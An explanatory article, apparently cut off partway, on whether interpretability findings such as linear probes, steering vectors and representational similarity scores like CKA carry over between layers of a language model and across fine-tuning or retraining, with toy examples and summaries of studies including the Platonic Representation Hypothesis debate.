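# Do interpretability findings about a model hold at other layers and after retraining?

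## Layers, directions, and what it means for a finding to hold elsewhere

Interpretability is the study of which properties of the input are encoded in a trained neural network's internal numbers, and which of those numbers its output depends on. Most current work concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers specify how such a model learns but not what it learns, so finding out what it learned requires looking inside.

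A language model has many layers, and researchers usually examine one. For example, they might find that the activations halfway through the network separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and conclude that the model represents harmfulness. They would need more experiments to know whether the same result holds a few layers later, or in the same model after further training.

### The residual stream

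A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture as a stack of layers with the same design, each containing an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between token positions. The feed-forward block, which interpretability researchers call the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately.

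Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what connects the layers. At each token position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream, which can be tens of thousands of numbers long in a large model. A layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. Writing h(ℓ) for the vector after layer ℓ:

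h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

Unrolled to the bottom of the stack, h(ℓ) is the token's initial embedding plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added.

Layers add to this sum without overwriting it, so a vector that layer 5 added is still a term at layer 30. A later layer can remove it only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which would cancel what the neurons detect. Space in the stream is also tight. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. A signal persists by default, which is the main reason to expect a finding at one layer to hold at the next, but later layers can erase the signal or bury it under larger ones.

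The residual stream also has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Layers 10 and 20 of the same model share a coordinate system, so a vector from one can be tried at the other, but two networks trained from scratch have no shared coordinates.

Models also differ in how many layers they have, so researchers often give a layer's position as relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) uses this measure.

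### Probes, interventions and dictionaries

An activation h is the vector a network computes at a given layer and token position. A direction is a unit vector w that researchers take to represent a concept, and they use the dot product w·h to measure how strongly the concept is present. The simplest way to find a direction is to take the average activation over examples where the concept is present and subtract the average over examples where it is absent.

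A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from activations. A linear probe's score is w·h + b, where b is a constant, so moving h perpendicular to w doesn't change the score. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A perfect probe gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Refitting means training a new probe at a new layer or in a new model instead of reusing the old one.

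A good probe shows that an activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that an activation can hold leftovers that no later computation uses. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, and check whether the output changes as predicted. In ablation, they remove part of the computation and see what breaks. To ablate a single direction w, they subtract the activation's component along it, giving h − (w·h)w. If nothing breaks, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

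A feature is either a concept as the model represents it or, more narrowly, one entry in a learned dictionary of directions. The usual dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder E turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder D rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimises the average of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h)

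The squared term penalises bad reconstruction. The other term penalises the total size of the entries in z, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off. L0 is the average number of features active at once. An SAE normally learns from activations at one place in one layer, so entry 4,071 of the layer-12 dictionary has no built-in counterpart at layer 13. A transcoder, a related tool, predicts an MLP block's output from its input. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads or features, and connections that a researcher says carries out a task.

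The logit lens needs no training. A transformer's last step multiplies the final activation by an output matrix, the unembedding, to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to a middle layer's activation, as if the model had stopped there. This gives sensible guesses for GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it fails on some other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess was often just the input token. They attribute this partly to what they call representational drift: the same feature may take a different form at different layers, while the output matrix fits only the last.

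Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a separate linear map and offset for each layer to translate that layer's activations into the form the output matrix takes as input. Belrose and colleagues also tested maps from Pythia-12B, an open research model, at layers other than the ones they were trained on. This added little error at nearby layers. It added more error when the two layers' activation statistics were less similar (rank correlation −0.78 between added error and similarity). Moving a map from a layer with a few abnormally large dimensions to one without them added more error than the reverse.

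### Cosine similarity and its chance level

Researchers compare two directions by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which for unit vectors is the dot product. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A cosine of 0.1 would seem negligible in two or three dimensions, but it is well above chance in a language model, where directions have many more dimensions.

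If the axes are rotated so that one of two unit vectors lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1. If the vector is random, no coordinate tends to be larger than the others, so each square averages 1/d and the typical cosine is around 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this argument to 384 dimensions and gets 0.051, or about 3 degrees either side of a right angle. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the full distribution, whose variance is exactly 1/d. For 4,096 dimensions, a common width, the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.0156, and the mean absolute cosine is about 0.012. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) sampled random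 pairs at roughly the width of Llama-3.1-70B and found that 99.9% had cosines within ±0.036.

A cosine of 0.3 at width 4,096 is 19 standard deviations from chance, but the angle between the two directions is still more than 70 degrees. A small p-value is evidence that the directions are far more similar than chance would produce, not that they are the same.

The random baseline is also too low, because real activations do not spread evenly over their dimensions. In Pythia-12B, Belrose and colleagues found two outlier dimensions, introduced at layer 4, that dominate the variance. Two directions that both have large components along such a dimension will have a high cosine whatever concepts they represent. Rescaling each coordinate before comparing directions helps, and so does measuring the cosine for control directions built from unrelated labels.

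### What can survive a move

Suppose a researcher has a finding at layer 10 and checks it at layer 20 or in a retrained model. The information survives if a refitted probe can still read the property. The direction survives if the old probe works unchanged. The causal effect survives if the same intervention still has the same effect on the output. The conclusion survives if a researcher who had started with the new layer or the retrained model would have said the same about the model. Some of these can hold when others fail, as a toy case in two dimensions shows.

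Suppose a request is either harmful (c = 1) or harmless (c = −1), and either a question (q = 1) or a command (q = −1). At layer 10 the activation is (c, q), so a probe that reads the first coordinate classifies harm perfectly. By layer 20 the model has rotated the activation by 90 degrees, to (−q, c).

A refitted probe uses the second coordinate and again classifies every request correctly. The old probe still uses the first coordinate, which now holds −q, so it labels every command harmful and every question harmless. It is right on two of the four kinds of request, no better than chance. The cosine between the old and new directions is 0.

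Steering fails in the same way. Adding (−2, 0) to a harmful request at layer 10 makes it harmless, and the rotation between the layers carries that change through to layer 20. Adding the same vector at layer 20 turns a command into a question and leaves its harmfulness unchanged. Whether the researcher's conclusion holds at both layers depends on how it was phrased. The claim that the model represents harmfulness along a single direction holds at both, but the claim that it represents harmfulness in its first coordinate holds only at layer 10.

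Few real cases are this clean, so add noise. Put the harmful and harmless requests around centres one unit either side of zero along the concept's axis, scatter them with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, and turn the axis by degrees. The refitted probe has an AUC of 0.998 throughout. The old probe does this:

| Angle turned | Cosine | AUC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.998 |
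| 30° | 0.87 | 0.993 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.921 |
| 73° | 0.29 | 0.796 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.500 |

A probe carried from one context to another may no longer point in the same direction as the difference between the two classes. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves that, for a class difference of fixed size, the gap between the classes along the old probe is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The cosine falls slowly at first as the angle grows, so a small change in direction shrinks the gap only slightly. If the cosine is negative, the probe ranks examples backwards.

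The proviso about size matters in a residual stream. For the clean turn above, the layers in between had to erase the old signal and write a new one. Suppose instead that they keep the old signal and add a second, stronger copy in a new dimension, so that (c, q, 0) becomes (c, q, 3c). The difference between the harmful and harmless averages now points mostly along the third axis, and its cosine with the old direction is 0.32, but the old probe still works perfectly. For this sort of reason, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes cosine, which measures how closely two probes' directions align, from transfer, which tests whether they make the same predictions.

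Real concept directions turn a great deal with depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models. For each of the 493 concept-model pairs, Henry took a stretch of layers around a peak in how well the concept's examples separate, and compared the concept's direction at the start of the stretch with its direction at the end. The mean cosine was 0.285, and the cosine was below 0.1 in 15.4% of pairs. Estimation noise can't account for this, since noise alone would have left the cosine near 0.97. However, Henry takes the absolute value of the cosine, so a complete reversal would count as no turn. The mean of 0.285 also fits the copying explanation as well as the erasing one. It shows that a refitted direction differs from the old one, but we can't tell from it how badly the old probe would do.

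In real networks too, the layer where a probe best detects an attribute can differ from the layer where steering has the most effect. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) probed and steered speech-recognition models layer by layer. For speaker sex or gender in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, the probe was most accurate at layer index 9, but steering helped most at 23, and the two rankings of layers were unrelated (correlation 0.004). For speaker age in HuBERT, another speech model, the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering. The rankings agreed well there (correlation 0.64), but the probe results alone could not have revealed this difference between the two cases.

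### Kinds of retraining

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Kinds of retraining differ in which of these they change.

Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights on new data. The coordinates carry over, so it makes sense to try the old probe directly. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the main test set changed by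 between −0.011 and +0.027.

The table above makes this less surprising, since a turn of 30 degrees lowers the toy probe's accuracy by half a percentage point. But the real probes in the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, more than the 82% to 86% that the angle alone predicts. Tsatsos's explanation is that part of the turn was in dimensions along which the prompts hardly vary.

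How much a model's activations change depends on the training. Some checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone had activations almost identical to the base model's (cosines of 0.9998 or more). Tsatsos excluded them because they could not test whether findings hold after retraining. SAEs do not always carry over well. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on base models were applied to the chat versions. The SAE for Mistral-7B worked almost as well as one trained for the chat version, but the one for Gemma 2B reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

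Retraining with a new seed keeps the architecture and data but changes the random starting point, so the two networks' coordinates no longer correspond. They could compute exactly the same thing and still show only chance-level cosine similarity between their directions for the same concept. A probe trained on the first network isn't a fair test of the second unless someone first fits a map between the two spaces. It is also fair to fit a new probe on the second network or to compare the conclusions drawn from each.

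Trott compared conclusions for one simple component, attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token, across nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models. They emerged at about the same moment in every run, after roughly a thousand training steps or 2 billion tokens. Their location was much less regular. Even in the smallest model they settled in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. "This model family grows previous-token heads early in training" passes the test, and "they are in layer 3" does not. (Trott identified the heads by where they direct attention and did not test what they contribute to the output.)

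A different architecture has different components, as when researchers try the logit lens on a recurrent network instead of a transformer. Moving to another model family usually changes everything at once, including the width of the residual stream, and cosine similarity is undefined for vectors with different numbers of dimensions. The method and the conclusion can still carry over. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where separately trained models learn the same algorithms, from strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They judge the evidence for strong universality to be thinner.

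### Why researchers study one layer at a time

One reason is the compute required. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) counts 110 steered runs per behaviour in a modest search of 22 layers with five strengths at each. Checking a second model doubles that number.

Researchers also choose layers out of habit. Henry lists three customary choices: the last layer, the layer where a probe scores highest, and a fixed spot somewhat past the middle. There is no strong reason to think any of them is right in general. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered two small models at the standard middle layer, and their output didn't change. Steering at a layer chosen with a variant of the logit lens did redirect it. Henry proposed probing just after the direction stops turning. This beat probing at the highest-scoring layer in 341 of 493 cases, but it beat control layers at matched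 depth in only 263, about what chance would give, so the advantage seems to have come from depth.

Many studies test every layer, but only to pick one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, scores a probe at all 32 layers on the training data, keeps the earliest layer with the highest score, and chooses the layers for steering separately. This is sound practice for building a detector, but it gives weaker evidence about the model, because the highest of 32 scores tends to be an overestimate. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer's apparent advantage over the output layer came entirely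 from choosing on the test data.

The effect can also be negligible. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) selected layers and reported results on separate data, and the AUROC at the chosen layer was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every model and concept. The layers Tsatsos's procedure picked for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which prompts it trained on, which suggests that many layers work about equally well and "the best layer" means little. That is encouraging for whether the finding holds elsewhere, but readers can't see it when a paper reports only the best layer.

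This matters more when someone relies on the finding for safety. Developers replace their models every few months, and an auditor with a working probe for harmful requests would like to keep using it rather than collect new labelled prompts for each release. Tsatsos's results are encouraging for the model families tested. They also show that a probe can carry over even if its label is inaccurate. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful, so part of what survived retraining was sensitivity to alarming language.

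A failed transfer would be hard to notice. In the toy example, the old probe still produces scores at layer 20 that are as large and definite as before, but they track whether the user asked a question. To discover this, an auditor would have to collect labelled prompts and test the probe again, which is most of the work that reusing it was meant to save.

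## Similarity scores between layers and between networks

A representational similarity score is a single number for how alike the activations of two layers, or two networks, are on the same inputs. Computing it doesn't require labelled prompts, as testing an old probe does, and unlike a cosine between directions, it can compare layers of different widths. An auditor could compute a score for each new model in minutes, but a high score wouldn't guarantee that earlier findings carry over, because every such score ignores some differences between the two sets of activations, and a probe may depend on those differences.

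### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed the most widely used score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Put the first layer's activations in a matrix X, with one row for each of n inputs and one column per dimension. Put the second layer's activations in Y, with the inputs in the same order. Linear CKA then takes four steps:

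1. Subtract each column's mean, so that a constant shift of all activations makes no difference.
2. Compute XXᵀ, an n × n table of the dot products between every pair of inputs. It records which inputs the layer represents alike. Do the same for YYᵀ.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products. The total equals ‖YᵀX‖²_F, where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.
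4. Divide by the sizes of the two tables.

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The similarity score is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long vector, and ranges from 0 to 1. The calculation doesn't compare the two layers' coordinates directly, because the tables contain only relations among inputs.

### What each score ignores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Procrustes distance finds the rotation Q that brings X closest to Y and measures the remaining gap, ‖Y − XQ‖. Nearest-neighbour overlap lists each input's k closest inputs in each layer and averages the fraction the two lists share.

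Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort these measures by the changes that leave them unaffected:

| Score | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores every invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | only if both sets are rescaled first | no |

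Nearest-neighbour overlap also doesn't change under any distortion that keeps each input's closest neighbours the same, even if the distances change a lot. SVCCA, a common variant of CCA, first discards the directions with the least variance, so its score is unaffected by an invertible map only if the map doesn't change which directions SVCCA keeps.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should not ignore every invertible map of a layer's activations, because some of these maps affect training. Gradient descent proceeds in the same way after the activations are rotated, but not after they are stretched. Networks trained from different seeds also end up with similar high-variance directions, and a score that ignores stretching discards that information. There is still a good argument for ignoring all invertible maps, since multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible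 matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the network's output the same, and so seems to change only how the network is described.

They also prove that such a score breaks down when the layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs. Suppose X and Y both have n linearly independent rows and p columns, with p ≥ n. Add p − n rows to X to make a square invertible matrix X′, and do the same for Y. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and XA = Y. A score s that ignores invertible maps must therefore satisfy, for any third set of activations Z,

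s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)

X and Y could be the activations of any two layers, so every layer gets the same score against Z. For example, with 1,000 prompts and a residual stream 4,096 wide, CCA would give layer 2 and layer 30 the same score.

Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different seeds and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same position. With linear CKA, the match was correct 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% and 10.6% for two versions of CCA.

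The advantage was not general. On transformers trained to translate English into German, every measure did reasonably well on activations from most of the points tested. For activations taken after the residual addition, linear CKA matched 73.6% of layers correctly and one version of CCA matched 95.2%. That test used 75,804 tokens, many more than the layers' width, so the case where the proof shows a problem did not arise.

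### A perfect score and a failed probe

In the toy model from the previous section, layer 10 represents a request as (c, q), where c is harmfulness and q is question form, and a rotation turns this into (−q, c) at layer 20. At layer 10, each of the four kinds of request has a dot product of 2 with itself, −2 with the request that differs in both respects, and 0 with the other two. These dot products are the same at layer 20, so CKA between the two layers is exactly 1, although the probe from layer 10 does no better than chance at layer 20. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives the general rule that CKA(XQ, Y) = CKA(X, Y) for any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning any rotation or reflection.

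The opposite happens when later layers add a stronger copy of the signal, turning (c, q, 0) into (c, q, 3c). The old probe still works, but CKA falls to 0.77. CKA therefore ranks these two cases in the wrong order for someone who wants to reuse a probe.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a refitted probe will work either. Suppose the activation is (c, 5q), where c is harmfulness and q is question form, which accounts for most of the variance. If the next layers erase harmfulness, leaving (0, 5q), no probe can detect harm there, yet CKA is 0.999. This happens because linear CKA weights each pair of directions by how much variance they carry in the two layers, as Kornblith and colleagues show. When they compared two image classifiers trained from different seeds, the networks shared about 10 of the 64 dimensions in the second-to-last layer, and the task had 10 classes. Safety researchers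 often look for properties that vary much less than the main content of the text, and CKA gives those almost no weight.

High similarity scores can still suggest what to test. In a network eight times the usual depth, Kornblith and colleagues found that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that the later layers did little. They confirmed this by training a separate classifier on each layer and finding that accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

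### How well CKA tracks known differences

There is no agreed true value for how similar two networks are. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) therefore built a benchmark, *ReSi*, from cases where it should at least be clear which networks are more similar than others. It covers 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images.

Two of its six tests use ten models that differ only in their training seed, and check whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three tests use groups of five models, with each group trained differently. One of these replaces some labels with random ones, another adds a shortcut to the data that gives away the answer, and the third uses altered copies of the training examples. Two models from the same group should score as more similar than two from different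 groups. The last test checks whether similarity falls as the distance between two layers of one model grows.

These linear CKA results come from one graph network (GraphSAGE), one language model (BERT, classifying film reviews) and one image classifier (ResNet18). In the group tests, a result of 1 means that every same-group pair scored higher than every mixed pair.

| Test | GraphSAGE | BERT | ResNet18 |
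|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference (correlation) | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Prediction difference (correlation) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Random labels (groups) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts (groups) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Altered copies (groups) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Layer distance (correlation) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Over all the tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. It did well for all three only on the test of telling how far apart two layers are. It was poor at separating BERT models that had learned to rely on a shortcut from those that had not, the kind of difference an auditor would want to catch. The best measures on that test reached only 0.64.

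Some of the low numbers may understate how well the measures work. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two models can behave identically but compute their answers differently, and a measure that detected this difference would get a lower result for doing so. The tests are also limited to the last hidden layer, except for the one on layer distance.

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) examined the last-layer limitation on the same benchmark. With ten seeds, and so 45 pairs of models, per setting, CKA's correlation with accuracy difference was 0.48 for the language model SmolLM2, −0.20 for the image classifier VGG19, and in between for four other architectures. Merging the tables of several layers into one before comparing networks raised the correlation from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT and from 0.48 to 0.58 for SmolLM2, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.17 for ResNet18. For the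 language models, layers spread over the whole depth best predicted differences in accuracy, and the deepest layers best predicted differences in individual outputs. The smaller changes mean little with only ten models per setting, but the BERT result suggests that a comparison at the last layer can miss most of what distinguishes two training runs.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The boldest claim based on similarity scores comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that capable networks trained on different data, for different goals and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world. The paper gives three reasons to expect this convergence. Fewer representations work for many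 tasks than for a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that models represent data more similarly as they become more capable. If that is right, a finding about one strong model has a good chance of holding in the next. The paper first compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs, measuring how much the models overlapped in which ten photographs they placed nearest to each one. Models that solved more of the tasks in a standard benchmark agreed more with one another. The paper then compared language models with image models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched an image model's neighbours among the pictures.

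The overlap between language and image models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that on average about 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. With 1,024 picture-caption pairs, chance would give about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is a strong or a weak result.

They also noted that the two kinds of model cannot agree completely, because a caption omits most of what is in a picture and no picture conveys a belief in free speech. Longer, more detailed captions raised the overlap. They added that models built for one narrow task may not converge at all, and that some of the similarity may come from researchers making similar choices.

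### How width, depth and the choice of layers inflate scores

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined the evidence for that hypothesis. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, and both properties raise raw similarity scores even when two models have nothing in common.

Wide layers can have a high linear CKA score even when they are unrelated. In many dimensions, a random vector's dot product with itself is large compared with its dot product with any other random vector. Every wide random layer therefore produces a table of dot products that is large along the diagonal and close to zero elsewhere, so any two of them look alike. For two layers of independent random numbers, each d wide, the expected linear CKA over n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.8 for 1,024 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. Real activations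 concentrate their variance in fewer dimensions, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with width. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, which doesn't depend on width.

Depth matters because researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they usually compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. This inflates the result, as picking the best-scoring probe does, but with many more candidates. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 768 pairs. Gröger and colleagues show that the excess is at most proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. This bound grows slowly, but the excess adds to a chance level that width has already raised.

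Their correction is to measure the chance level directly. They shuffle the inputs in one model, so that the activation for one picture is paired with the caption of another, and compute the score again. Shuffling keeps each model's width and spread and destroys only the correspondence between them. After many shuffles they take a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed about 5% of the time, and rescale the observed score s:

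calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

After correction, a raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. A raw CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.44, so the lower raw score is now the higher one. When the reported figure is a maximum over layer pairs, each shuffle must apply to all layers at once, and the threshold must come from the maximum of the shuffled scores. In simulations, correcting each pair separately and then taking the highest score still gave inflated results.

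They applied the correction to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model. It lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and their similarity to the image models from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by linear CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 when it was measured by Procrustes distance. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More able language models matched the image models more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were, since a version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after the correction. The pattern was the same for video models.

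The correction establishes the zero point of the similarity score, but not how high a score must be for a finding to carry over. Gröger and colleagues note that similarity has no true scale to check against. The correction helps even less within a single model, because two layers of the same network are certainly related and would easily pass the test.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the hypothesis can answer that they had hardly used the evidence that the correction removed. Huh and colleagues reported in their appendix that CKA showed only a very weak trend, and they chose nearest-neighbour overlap for that reason. They considered CKA too strict because it gives the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, as much weight as the similarity of related things. The correction left their nearest-neighbour results almost unchanged. Gröger and colleagues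 say that they refine the hypothesis rather than refute it, and they propose an "Aristotelian" version in which models converge on which inputs are near each other.

This is a good reply to the charge that the convergence was an artefact, but a weaker defence of the original wording. Huh and colleagues wrote that models increasingly measure distances between datapoints in similar ways, and the distances did not agree. Choosing a new measure after another has shown little is also a way of searching for a result, though here the result survived a test designed by other researchers.

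*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) gives the defenders more support. It argues that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, since nearest-neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure of which inputs are related. Each model's n inputs are joined in a minimum spanning tree, the network of n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length. The measure counts the links that two models share, regardless of their lengths. After the same correction for chance, this overlap also tended to rise with the models' capacity. Agreement on relations therefore seems to extend beyond local neighbourhoods.

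It is less clear how far the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its single nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the tree's links. Some of the "global" agreement measured with the tree may therefore be the local agreement counted again.

You et al. then gave each shared link a weight that shrinks as the two models' distances for that link diverge. As they made the weighting stricter, alignment fell and the trend with capacity flattened, at both the local and the global scale. At their strictest setting, however, distances that differ by only 0.1% get a weight of about 0.00005. No one should expect separately trained models to match that closely, so the gradual weakening at milder settings is more informative.

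Agreement between two networks may also have less to do with capability than the hypothesis suggests. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained identical networks on independent samples of noisy data. For a two-layer linear network, they derived the exact correlation between the two hidden representations. When signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.17 with half as many training examples as input dimensions, 0 with equally many, and 0.5 with twice as many. Adding data can therefore reduce the similarity between two training runs before increasing it. They found the same dip in nonlinear networks and on real data, and closer alignment did not always come with better performance on new data. The results show that clean data alone can make representations agree, although these networks are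 far smaller than language models.

### Stating which changes count

Yao and colleagues argue that the dispute can't be settled without specifying which transformations leave a representation "the same". By the 2019 proof, allowing every invertible linear map nearly guarantees convergence whenever the models' layers are wider than the number of examples in the sample, but models with different widths and training goals will almost never converge if only rotations and shifts are allowed. The measures in use fall between these extremes, and researchers have implicitly decided which transformations to allow by choosing a measure.

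The same applies to a direction copied from one layer to another. Yao and colleagues point out that the direction need not mean the same thing at the new layer just because both layers have the same number of dimensions. Copying it assumes that the map between the layers leaves the direction unchanged, which is a reasonable guess for neighbouring layers.

Probes and steering vectors transform differently between layers. If a later layer's activation is Ah, where h is the earlier activation, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become the inverse transpose of A times w to give the same scores. Suppose v and w are both (1, 1), and A doubles the first coordinate. The steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe becomes (0.5, 1), so their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8. If A were a pure rotation, they would still point the same way. A map fitted between two layers or two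 models therefore has to be applied differently to probes and steering vectors.

Some geometric findings about an attention head depend on its particular weights, not just on the function the model computes. A head compares vectors called queries and keys only through their dot products. In standard attention, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. But it can change the angles among the keys to almost anything, so a paper that reports those angles describes only one of the many settings of the weights that compute the same function.

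Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one particular set of weights is worth knowing, because developers deploy one particular set. They add that anyone who attributes that geometry to something more general than a single training run has to show that it is stable across seeds and runs, and that researchers rarely do this.

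## A preference direction in Gemma 3, moved from layer to layer

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* directly tested whether a direction keeps its meaning at other layers. It used Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer Google model whose weights anyone can download. It trained a probe at each layer for how much the model prefers one task to another, then tried each probe on all the other layers.

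The researchers collected 6,000 tasks, including real ChatGPT requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks at a time and let it choose which one to do. From these choices they estimated a utility μ for each task by maximum likelihood, so a task that wins more often, and against stronger rivals, gets a higher value. They then gave the model each task alone and recorded the activation x at the end-of-turn token, the marker that closes the user's message. The probe predicts utility from that activation:

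μ̂ = w·x + b

They fitted w by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to set the penalty and kept 1,000 for testing. At layer 32, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the measured utilities of new tasks, and 0.834 when the training tasks included none on the same topic.

There is decent evidence that this probe detects more than the subject of the task. By default it scored benign tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt told the model to play a cruel character. The order did not reverse for a similar probe trained on another model's text embeddings of the same conversations.

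### Two families of layers

The researchers fitted a new probe at every third layer from 2 to 59. Preference was already readable at layer 2, with a correlation of about 0.6. The correlation climbed smoothly to a peak of 0.825 at layer 32 in this sweep, then declined slowly.

The probes' directions were less uniform. Those from layers 29 to 59 formed one group, in which every pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 and neighbouring probes had at least 0.8. A cosine of 0.5 is far above chance in Gemma's 5,376 dimensions, but it still means the two directions are 60 degrees apart. The directions from layers 2 to 17 formed a second, looser group, nearly at right angles to the first.

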